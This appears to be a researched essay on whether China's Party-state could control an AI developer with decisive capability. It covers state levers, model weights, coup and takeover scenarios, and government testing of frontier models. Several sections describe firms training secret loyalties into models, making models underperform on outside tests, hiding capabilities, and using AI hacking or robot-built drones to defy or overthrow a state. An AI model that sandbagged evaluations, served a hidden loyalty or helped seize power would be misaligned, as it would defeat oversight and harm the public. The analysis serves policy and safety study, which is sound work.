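# Whether the Chinese state could still control a firm that held decisive AI capability

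## The Chinese state, its AI firms and the meaning of decisive capability

The Chinese Communist Party directs China's ministries, courts, police and armed forces through Party committees. The Party and the government bodies under it together make up the Party-state. Most of the country's leading AI developers, however, belong to private founders and investors, who hire their own researchers, choose what to build and compete for customers. The Party-state keeps these firms in line because it can penalize them and withhold things they need. This leverage rests on the usually unstated assumption that the state knows more than any company, can overpower any company and can do without any one of them. A developer with sufficiently advanced AI might put that assumption in doubt.

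### The developers

Five companies matter most. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is probably the best known abroad. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund's AI research unit, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026), and he still owns more than two-thirds of it. Its cheap and capable chatbot upset the American industry in January 2025, according to Swissinfo's *Os principais atores da IA na China*. Liang's stated aim is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that he repeated this aim to investors several times in one month.

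Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, runs Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, which has more than 300 million monthly users according to Swissinfo. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that Yang Zhilin founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, makes the GLM series.

None of the five is a state-owned enterprise, though some have received state money. The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI to operate in Singapore, jobs post shows* (2026) lists China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, among Moonshot's backers. Only some of the five are private in the sense that the public cannot buy their shares. Alibaba and Zhipu trade in Hong Kong, Zhipu only since January 2026, while ByteDance remains unlisted. Moonshot and DeepSeek were aiming to list in early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s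 next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026).

Observers disagree about how far the state steers these companies. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, examined more than 6,000 records that AI developers had filed with Chinese regulators up to November 2025 and concluded that private companies, rather than the state, drive development. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes the relationship with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The stage consists of power stations, data-centre hubs in the western provinces, guaranteed demand for Chinese-made chips and a steady supply of trained engineers. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) took a harsher view, writing after a seven-month joint investigation that the developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". The committee was trying to persuade Congress to act against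 Chinese models, so its conclusions need discounting, but the state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing it lists fit Yu's account fairly well. The state funds much of the infrastructure and resources the firms depend on, and mostly leaves them to decide how to use them.

### The state bodies and their levers

AI firms deal most often with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which registers AI services before the public may use them. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning body, also announces security decisions on foreign investment. The Ministry of Commerce controls technology exports. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecoms networks and much of the electronics industry, and the Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence.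 Among the Party's own bodies, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission sets the policy that the CAC carries out, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection investigates members for corruption and disloyalty, and Party cells organise the members who work inside a company.

The state's means of putting pressure on a firm range from mild to violent. It can take a "golden share", a small stake, often 1%, with special rights such as a board seat or a veto. It can work through the firm's Party cell. It can delay or refuse a registration, a stock-market listing, a foreign investment or a technology export, and it can direct electricity, chips, subsidies and public contracts to a competitor instead. Officials can summon a founder, fine the company, make the founder disappear from public life or impose an exit ban, which stops a person from leaving China. Police or soldiers can arrest the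 staff, occupy the data centres and seize the machines.

Moonshot's preparations for its listing show that the state's milder forms of pressure can work without open confrontation. Many Chinese start-ups have held their shares through companies registered offshore, and Beijing now presses them to give up that arrangement before they go public. According to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*, which relays reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, Moonshot is dissolving its Cayman Islands holding company and moving its investors' stakes into the Chinese firm; StepFun, a competitor, has already done the same. Moonshot is restructuring because its founders wanted a Hong Kong listing, which the state could obstruct. The same pressure would have had less effect on a developer that did not need new shareholders.

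### Weights, compute and release

An AI model of the kind these firms build is a file of numbers, known as parameters or weights. In training, a developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through a network of simple calculations and adjusts the numbers until the network's answers improve. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) distinguishes pretraining, which builds the model's basic abilities and takes a great deal of computing power, from post-training, which refines how it performs particular tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). At one byte per parameter, that comes to 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an external hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without its developer's help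 or consent.

Chips are harder to move. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Chinese developers get it from Nvidia chips inside China, Nvidia chips rented in data centres abroad, and Huawei's Ascend processors. In November 2026 the United States extended its export controls to some of the overseas data centres. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all access to the overseas data centres could stretch the interval between its major releases from about six months to more than a year, VOA reports. Control over the supply of compute therefore gives Washington, as well as Beijing, leverage over Chinese developers.

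An AI developer decides who can have its model's weights. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have all published weights for anyone to download. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads, and outsiders have built more than 200,000 variants of them, according to The Standard's *ByteDance, Zhipu AI, and Alibaba named to TIME's top 10* (2026). No government can recall weights that have been copied so widely. Beijing at first welcomed the spread of Chinese models as a form of soft power, but by mid-2026 officials were reconsidering, according to Huang and Li's *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love*. The measures under discussion included a stricter review before release, and delayed publication or restricted foreign access for any model in which reviewers found sensitive technology.

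A developer can also deploy a model internally, using it inside the company before or without public release, for example to write software, run experiments or plan strategy. A firm's strongest system would run this way first. China's filing system was built to monitor public opinion and social stability, and it mostly does not cover internal deployment. Qian notes that the registry leaves out internal corporate use and records families of models rather than versions, so a much stronger successor can fall under an old entry.

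### Three thresholds

A firm has decisive AI capability against its own government if its AI systems are good enough to let it outplan, outhack or outproduce the state bodies meant to control it. This is a lower bar than the "decisive strategic advantage" discussed in debates about great-power rivalry, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines as a position that allows military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. A Chinese company would only have to outdo particular officials in Beijing, and it could conceivably do so while still trailing its American competitors. But it would need an advantage over everything the state can field, including models that ministries download, buy or commandeer from the firm's rivals.

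The case that such a gap could open comes from *AI-enabled coups*, a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group might use AI to seize power, in an autocracy as much as in a democracy. It is concerned with a few people having exclusive access to systems that surpass the best human experts in strategic planning, cyber offence and weapons development. The report takes an estimate that the largest AI company in 2030 will command about 10²³ calculations per second, and divides it by estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The result is between a million and ten billion digital workers, provided that AI by then uses computation as efficiently as a brain does. If each also thinks ten times as fast as a person, and works 24 hours a day instead of eight, it does 30 days of human thinking in one day.

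Those figures are for the world's biggest company and rest on a generous assumption. A Chinese developer with a thousandth of the computing power would run between a thousand and ten million such workers. The low end is the size of a respectable research institute, and no ministry could match the high end. The report says that the capabilities it describes are far beyond today's systems.

A firm has outmatched the state's analysts when it can predict what officials will do and they can no longer check what it tells them. Suppose regulators order a review of an unreleased model. The firm uses its AI system to study every earlier decision by the same office, draft the submission, predict the questions and identify which abilities the reviewers' tests will fail to reveal. The reviewers approve the model in good faith. The company has in effect made the decision, without breaking into anything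 or refusing an order.

The firm and the security services would compete over secrecy and access. If the company's AI agents were already inside the Ministry of State Security's network, they could read an order to detain a founder days before officers carried it out. The firm could then move the founder or the model weights, or disable the systems the officers rely on.

Some evidence already bears on this threshold. In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits (working attacks on flaws in software) without human help, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.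 The developer competes with Zhipu and the committee belongs to a legislature hostile to China, but the institute's finding points the same way. Even if the developer's report is accurate, the model does not put Zhipu ahead of the Chinese state, because Zhipu published the weights and the Ministry of State Security, like anyone else, can run the model on its own machines. The committee also describes a series of breaches at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Whoever the attacker was, the breaches gave DeepSeek no power over anybody. A firm would have to keep such a model to itself to outhack its own government.

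The economic planners would lose power over the firm more gradually. The NDRC and its provincial counterparts decide where power lines, chip plants and data centres should go, and Yu describes how they now plan wind farms, nuclear plants and coal plants together with clusters of data centres. If a firm's systems forecast electricity demand better than the planners, scheduled the grid, raised the output of chip factories and designed the next generation of machinery, ministries would at first consult the firm and eventually follow its advice, because output would fall whenever they didn't. A fine or a stop order would then harm the economy that the planners are responsible for.

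### Crossing one and not the others

These abilities may not arrive together, partly because AI speeds up some kinds of work more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI would accelerate fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, much more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Hacking is one of the fast fields, since an AI can find out within seconds whether an attack on a piece of software worked and then try again, whereas a chip factory takes years to build. By this reasoning, a developer could surpass the security services at hacking long before it could outproduce anyone.

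The state's own strengths are uneven too. Officials make their important decisions in closed meetings, so even a brilliant forecaster may guess them wrong for lack of information. The security services have informants and can walk into a building and unplug the computers. But an industrial group with years of data on shoppers, warehouses and factories could make itself indispensable to the planners, even if its AI were only ordinary at breaking into networks.

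*AI-enabled coups* suggests that once AI can do the work of improving AI, progress might become so quick that all the dangerous capabilities appear at around the same time, rather than spread out. Whether that happens is among the most contested questions in the field. Amadori and colleagues describe a large camp, the "replacement doctrine", whose members expect AI to take over many human tasks without giving anyone the military means to prevail over everyone else. If they are right, a firm may never become decisively better at hacking than a major security service. It could still become too important to the economy to punish, since that requires only widespread automation and a dominant supplier.

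As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, no Chinese developer has crossed any of these thresholds. But the filing system has gaps, and a firm that had crossed one might well keep quiet about it. The firms' visible behaviour is more reassuring for Beijing. Moonshot is dismantling its offshore structure ahead of a listing, and its next flagship model depends on chips that it rents abroad. A company that had outgrown the state would hardly need to do either. Every case on record therefore involves a firm weaker than the government that disciplined it. Any judgement about a stronger firm is an inference, and has to start with how much the result of each lever depended on the firm's weakness.

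## The argument that state leverage expires, and the reply that force outlasts it

Forecasts about a firm that could outmatch the state have to rest on general arguments about power. Some writers expect the state's leverage to expire. They argue that rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, and that advanced AI could do those people's work for whoever controls it. Others expect the leverage to last because a company has no army, and its buildings, its staff and their families are all on the state's territory. Both groups write mostly about the United States. None of these writers argues at length that a Chinese developer could escape the Party-state, so applying their reasoning to China is an inference.

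### Power without people

In their 2025 Forethought report *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case that state leverage expires. They write that even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. The dictator's power is limited because any of these people can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell someone about it.

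Coups depend on cooperation too. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a coordination problem. Soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to be on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the rest will do. That is why plotters capture the radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, the claim comes true, and a tenth of the army can bring down a government that most soldiers wanted to keep. People can also withdraw their cooperation afterwards. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders handed power back because of discontent across society.

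Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has overthrown the government it supplies, and the need for people also helps explain this. A company that builds fighter aircraft does not command the pilots, and because governments buy from several manufacturers, the companies would have to conspire with one another. AI could remove both obstacles, since autonomous weapons need no pilots and a developer with a long lead might end up designing most of them.

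The change could begin with an ordinary management decision inside a company. In a scenario from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, a developer builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, and managers reply that limits would slow the work down. The company then has a workforce that will carry out legal instructions its engineers might have refused.

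This matters for China because the state learns about a company largely through the people in it. Davidson says that a laboratory that told its staff about a planned coup would soon regret it, because the staff belong to the wider society and talk. Chinese officials can question, promote or frighten an engineer, but they have no such influence over ten thousand software agents that only the founder controls.

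The founder would also have the best agents before anyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that once AI speeds up AI research, the few months between internal use and release could amount to an enormous gap in ability, and that companies might never release their models' most dangerous skills. A chief executive could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring, saying this would save time, and fewer employees would need access as AI took over their research. The company's leaders could instruct a model to do badly when outsiders test it. A head of state would have to intervene heavily in the development process to get exclusive access, which the company has by default.

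### How a company could use it

*AI-enabled coups* describes several ways a developer might turn this advantage into power over a state. It could train a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, into systems that the army later buys. It could hack the army's autonomous weapons, which might share the same flaws if one company's AI had designed most of them. Or it could build its own force. In the scenario for this last method, a company automates its research and then everything else, replaces its employees, raises trillions of dollars and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones and uses them against military and government leaders. The force need not be large. Davidson and his co-authors count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and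 2010, and some needed only a few battalions.

This last scenario is hard to imagine in China, because Beijing would have to let a private company acquire the land, electricity and machinery for a huge industrial base and not object until the robots were running. The hacking route needs less physical preparation, but it works only after the army has handed much of its force to autonomous systems.

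Davidson has his own doubts about the company routes. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights could discover a secret loyalty years later, using a test that did not exist when the company trained it. Armed forces would run hundreds of specialised systems rather than one model, contractors would review the designs, and military security staff already look for foreign sabotage. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by any route, at about 10%, and calls the number "very made up". He gives no figure for a company in China. There, as in Russia, he worries that the existing ruler would use loyal AI to make his position permanent, because he already has so much control. Taken alone, Davidson's remarks on China suggest that the Party leadership would gain from AI.

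But a firm can escape the government's control without overthrowing it, as long as it can refuse an order and survive. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar describes a quieter process in which organisations with much better AI would understand events sooner, strike cleverer deals and turn public opinion against their opponents. Laws and institutions would survive on paper while decisions moved elsewhere. At present, she points out, anyone who wants to run Amazon or invade a country needs thousands of willing people, which limits how extreme a project can be. Without that limit, a Chinese developer could keep its registrations up to date, hold its Party meetings and pay its taxes while making the decisions itself.

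The obvious objection is that nearly everyone else would lose, including most of the current elite and every rival company, so they would band together to stop it. Hadshar accepts that this is the strongest argument against her, but replies that the change might come too quickly, that people might not recognise it, that war or mass unemployment might distract them, and that high returns on capital could buy off many who would otherwise resist. These are good reasons to worry about a democracy with scattered institutions, but they are weaker for China, where the people with most to lose already belong to one organisation that exists to coordinate them. The Party could still fail to notice, or some of its leaders could decide they would do better as the firm's allies, but it would not have to build a coalition from nothing.

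Beijing can also follow Davidson's suggestion and have models trained separately by two companies audit each other for hidden loyalties, or let one run a weapon while the other can shut it down. China has at least five serious developers. The method works as long as none of them pulls far ahead of the rest, which is also when the state has least to fear.

### Power over premises

Those who expect the state to prevail argue that police can enter a data centre and that officials can cut a model's power without understanding how it works. Even if a founder's AI predicted his arrest a week in advance, he would still have to hide somewhere, and his parents and children may be easier to find than he is. Davidson himself told AXRP that a government could gain a great deal of control over how companies use their AI if it tried, because it has a monopoly on force.

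Leopold Aschenbrenner goes further in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some form of government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The leading companies might merge more or less voluntarily, or work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than being nationalised outright. One of his reasons is that a private company probably cannot protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service without the state's help. Another is that no government will let a chief executive command what would be its most powerful weapon. He expects officials to react late and then move very fast, as they did in March 2020, when the United States went within weeks from dismissing Covid to shutting down and spending trillions of dollars.

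Aschenbrenner concedes that if private companies did develop superintelligence on their own, it is "quite plausible" that their chief executives could overthrow the American government. They wouldn't need their employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of those employees by then. So he believes that the state will step in before the contest takes place, not that force always beats intelligence. He calls the timing, rather than the outcome, the open question. His argument does not show that a government that has already waited too long could regain control.

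The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) does imagine a Chinese case. Its fictional American company, OpenBrain, keeps the White House informed about its most dangerous model because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". The president considers nationalising the firm but holds off after advisers warn that this would destroy what makes it valuable. China's leader hesitates less and begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. Companies have to share what they know, the best researchers gradually join a collective led by a company called DeepCent, and a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power station receives more than 80% of the country's new chips. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's latest model, and DeepCent's engineers hurry to get it running.

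DeepCent's position in the story supports the case for state control better than any argument about police. The government supplies the company's chips, its electricity, its protection from foreign sabotage and its best model, which was stolen. DeepCent could hardly turn against the state, at least until it could make its own chips and train a better model.

The scenario has been less accurate about Beijing's intentions. DeepSeek and Moonshot spent 2026 raising private money and preparing to list their shares, and no forced merger of Chinese laboratories has become public. This miss is informative because Kokotajlo and his co-authors had described their forecasts through 2026 as much better grounded than the later ones. It suggests that Beijing sees less urgency than they supposed, or prefers competition among companies, but it is little evidence of whether the state could force a merger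 if it wanted to.

Aschenbrenner's American critics also focus on what a government will choose to do. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that AI may soon automate every cognitive job and decide military competition, but denies that a state takeover has to follow. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that his talk of national security is not neutral and makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. The choice matters even more in China, where the government faces fewer legal obstacles to a takeover. A state that can seize a company at any time may delay because it always expects another chance.

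Force also depends on cooperation. Singh's account of coups applies to police and soldiers carrying out a raid, since each officer obeys partly because he expects his colleagues to obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that someone with superior hacking ability could break into military communications and make it seem that a coup had already succeeded. A company could use similar hacking to forge a countermanding order or make a raid look like the private venture of a disgraced official. This would probably help it more against a large operation than a small one, because occupying a dozen data centres in several provinces requires many units to trust their instructions, while arresting a founder takes only a few officers.

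### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon's theory of the "obsolescing bargain" helps to show what AI would have to change. *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) describes how bargains between multinational companies and host governments tend to go out of date. Before a foreign company opens a copper mine, it can choose among countries. The host government lacks money and expertise, so it offers low taxes and other generous terms. Once the company has sunk the shaft and built the railway, it can't move them. The risk that justified the generous terms has passed, local engineers learn to run the mine, and the government raises taxes, demands a share or takes the mine over.

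The theory fits an AI company's data centres fairly well, because the company can't move them, they need a connection to the grid, and the state can tax or occupy them as it could a mine. It fits the rest of the business badly. Bargains of this kind have lasted longer where technology changes quickly, because a government that seizes a factory gets its current products but loses the ones the company would have developed next. AI is an extreme example, since a model can fall behind its competitors within months. A government that took the weights but lost the researchers would own a valuable model that soon became outdated.

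Vernon's host government also grows stronger because its own people learn the business. With decisive AI capability, the state could instead understand the business less well each year, if the firm's systems were doing most of the research and officials saw only what the firm showed them. Meanwhile, the state would need the firm more as the economy came to rely on its models. In Vernon's mines, the bargain shifts in the government's favor because the government needs the company less after the investment.

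AI might reverse the part of the bargain that depends on knowledge while leaving the part that depends on fixed assets much as it was. Which part matters more would depend largely on chips. Today a developer has to replace its processors every few years and keep adding more, and every purchase gives the authorities another chance to set terms. They would have less leverage if AI let the firm do much more with each chip, or if the firm learned to design and manufacture its own.

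A Chinese developer also begins from a weaker position than Vernon's multinationals. A foreign mining company could go elsewhere before it invested, and afterwards its own government might protest on its behalf. Liang Wenfeng and Yang Zhilin are Chinese citizens with Chinese companies, and no foreign government is likely to defend them if Beijing changes the terms. Even a large gain in bargaining power might leave them far from independent.

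### When defiance would pay

A small model makes it easier to see what the two camps disagree about. Suppose a firm has to decide whether to defy an order. Let B be the benefit of complying, which includes the profits and freedom the firm keeps by obeying. Let V be the value of independence if defiance succeeds, C the punishment if it fails, and p the chance of success. Defiance brings V with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth pV − (1 − p)C. The firm does better by defying the state if

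pV − (1 − p)C > B

which is the same as saying that p must be greater than (B + C) / (V + C).

If B = 10, C = 200 and independence is worth 100, defiance is worthwhile only when p exceeds 210/300, or 0.70. If AI makes independence worth 1,000, because the firm could dominate whole industries with its models, the threshold falls to 210/1,200, or 0.175. If the punishment the state can inflict also halves, perhaps because officials are afraid to shut down a system that the economy relies on, the threshold falls to 110/1,100, or 0.10. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real company.

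| Situation | B | V | C | Defiance pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence is worth little | 10 | 100 | 200 | 0.70 |
| Independence is worth ten times as much | 10 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.175 |
| The state can also inflict only half the punishment | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |

Harsher threats would not easily make up for the bigger prize. With V at 1,000, the state would have to raise the punishment from 200 to 2,300 to bring the threshold back up to 0.70. It could do the same with the punishment still at 200 by raising the value of compliance from 10 to 640, for example with contracts, chips and more commercial freedom. A government that expected its threats to weaken would therefore have good reason to reward compliance more.

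Threats to take the model away work against this, because they reduce what the firm keeps by complying. Suppose obeying means handing over the weights, so B becomes −50. With V at 1,000 and C at 100, defiance would be worthwhile even with a one-in-twenty chance of success.

These results support the view that leverage expires, but only for a firm with some real chance of success. Anyone who thinks that police and prisons will always be decisive can reply that p is close to zero. At p = 0.02, with B at 10 and C at 100, independence would have to be worth more than 5,400 for defiance to be the better choice. Punishment also cannot always be measured on the same scale as profits. If a founder regards life in prison and the ruin of his family as a loss of 10,000, p must exceed 0.91 even when independence is worth 1,000. The disagreement is therefore mostly about p, and about whether the state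 can still reach the people who make the decision.

The model assumes that the founder wants the highest average payoff regardless of risk, but real founders may be patriotic or frightened, or may care more about building powerful AI than about who owns it. Liang's stated goal of building artificial general intelligence could make him value independence, or it could make him content to work for a state that gave him enough chips.

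It also treats the firm as one person. The founder risks prison, an investor risks money, and an engineer might be rewarded for telling the authorities what the other two were planning. A single informant would lower p for everyone. Replacing employees with AI would reduce this danger, but the AI might be disloyal too. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argues that a company able to train a hidden loyalty into its AI ought to wonder whether the AI has hidden aims of its own. Davidson thinks good internal tests could settle most of the doubt, but he agrees that a company with serious worries would hesitate to deploy its systems quickly. A founder who relied on AI to defy Beijing would need it to be obedient as well as capable.

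Defiance is seldom a single open refusal. A firm can delay, hide a capability, hand over an older model, or obey in one province and not in another. Each of these brings less independence than an open break but also a smaller punishment, so it might be worth trying even if the chance of success were much lower. A firm that got away with one refusal would still be subject to the government it had offended, and would have to resist it again the following year. Unlike someone who seizes power, it would not be able to change the laws or dismiss the police.

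Most importantly, the state does not have to wait for the firm to decide. If officials expect p to rise, they have a reason to act while it is still low, even against a company that has done nothing wrong. A founder who understands this has a reason to make his models look weaker than they are. Officials would then need a way to measure a model's abilities without relying on the founder's word.

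## Whether state bodies can judge a frontier model for themselves

To restrain a firm while it is still too weak to resist, officials have to notice that it is getting stronger, whereas they can punish a founder for an indiscreet speech without knowing anything about his models. To assess a model independently, they have to learn that it exists, get access to it before release, have the tests, staff and computing power to examine it, and interpret the results. Chinese institutes can do most of this for models that anyone can download, but there is no public evidence that they have done so for a powerful model that its developer kept private.

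### Finding the model and getting access

A developer that wants customers in China cannot easily hide a model from the CAC, because it must register a chatbot before the public may use it. Officials sometimes hear of models before registration. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), which cites three people familiar with the talks, Chinese authorities had spent the previous month meeting leading technology firms about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. It is unknown whether officials had tried any of the unreleased models or whether the firms had mentioned all of them.

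China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services oblige providers to cooperate with inspections and to explain their training data and algorithms on request. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, mostly has to ask developers for access. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* reports that AISI had early access to Mythos Preview, a model made by the American company Anthropic.

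Access to a model can mean sending questions to the developer's servers or holding a copy of the weights. An evaluator that only sends questions cannot be sure which model is answering, and the developer can see what it asks. With the weights, the evaluator can run the model on its own machines as often as it likes.

The difference affected the testing of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI postponed its standard cyber tests of K3 until the weights were out. Before then, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a joint preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026). But they ran only a selection of tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and based their overall estimate on a single benchmark, according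 to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

A Chinese regulator could order a developer to hand over the weights, and running them would not take many scarce chips. An Nvidia H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so about 20 of them are enough to load K3 at one byte per parameter. Training the model took far more. American export controls may therefore slow Chinese developers but do little to hinder Chinese evaluators. A regulator would find it harder to know which weights to ask for.

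### The Chinese testers

The CAC tests models before registration, but it mainly checks whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable. A model that can break into a ministry's network could still pass.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tests more widely. In 2025 its AI Safety Benchmark project published results on how often Chinese models invent facts and on the safety risks of models that write code. A separate programme, Fangsheng, compares models by ability. These tests help a buyer decide whether a product is good and reliable, but they do not measure whether a model could defeat a security service. CAICT also leads an industry alliance to which many developers belong, and companies apply to it for certification. This shows it a good deal of the industry, but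 mostly what companies choose to submit.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, comes closest to testing for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, written with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, and a technical report with test results. The tests covered cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI agents. Each area had a yellow line as an early warning and a red line marking intolerable risk. None of the models crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none crossed it for cyber attacks or uncontrolled AI research. An update in February 2026 examined five of the seven areas in more detail.

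The laboratory builds its own Intern models, so its staff do not need a company's engineers to explain how a large model works. But building models also makes the laboratory a competitor, so a company might well look for reasons to delay giving it an unreleased one. The laboratory's published tests concern models that were already available.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions presented at the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is a network that includes CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and Tsinghua University. It represents Chinese experts in discussions with foreign institutes. It is sometimes described as China's equivalent of the British institute, but it is not known to have published any tests of its own, so it adds little to what its members can already do.

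Published work is a poor guide to what the Ministry of State Security or the army does in private. Either could test a released model without telling anyone, and the ministry's hackers would recognise a dangerous result faster than most academics. To test an unreleased model, they would need the developer's cooperation, an informant or a break-in.

### What good tests can and cannot measure

The British tests of Mythos Preview show how much a well-equipped state body can learn about a model with early access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

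The institute also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. It estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that within about a month a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

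Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 11% and 60%. This uncertainty doesn't matter to a government that only wants to know whether a model can take over a network at all, since one success shows that it can. The token limit matters more. AISI allowed each attempt on the simulated networks up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that point. A developer with more computing power could presumably get more out of the model than AISI did.

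The simulated networks also had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, which is what a security ministry would most want to know about a model built in its own country.

American testers have concentrated on Chinese models, which they can test without permission because the developers publish the weights. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia chips in the cloud in April 2026, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to confirm that it had set the model up correctly. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. But using a set of tests it had fixed in advance, CAISI found the model roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

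| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
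| Capture-the-flag hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

The gap is largest on the last three tests, which DeepSeek's own report does not include. PortBench is not public, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have gone to only a few outside parties, so DeepSeek could hardly have prepared its model for them. A state that relied on the developer's choice of tests would have judged V4 Pro to be six months more advanced than CAISI did.

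To turn separate scores into one measure, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and takes the chance that the model solves the task to be

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3 to the power of 2.3, or about 12.5. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

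Beijing could adapt this method by putting a firm's unreleased model on the same scale as the models that ministries can already run, and watching for a gap. A 460-point lead over everything the state could field would be a clear warning. But CAISI measures hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. None of its tests covers predicting what a regulator will decide or running a province's electricity grid. Evaluators are therefore much better placed to notice that a firm could outhack the state than that it could outplan or outproduce it.

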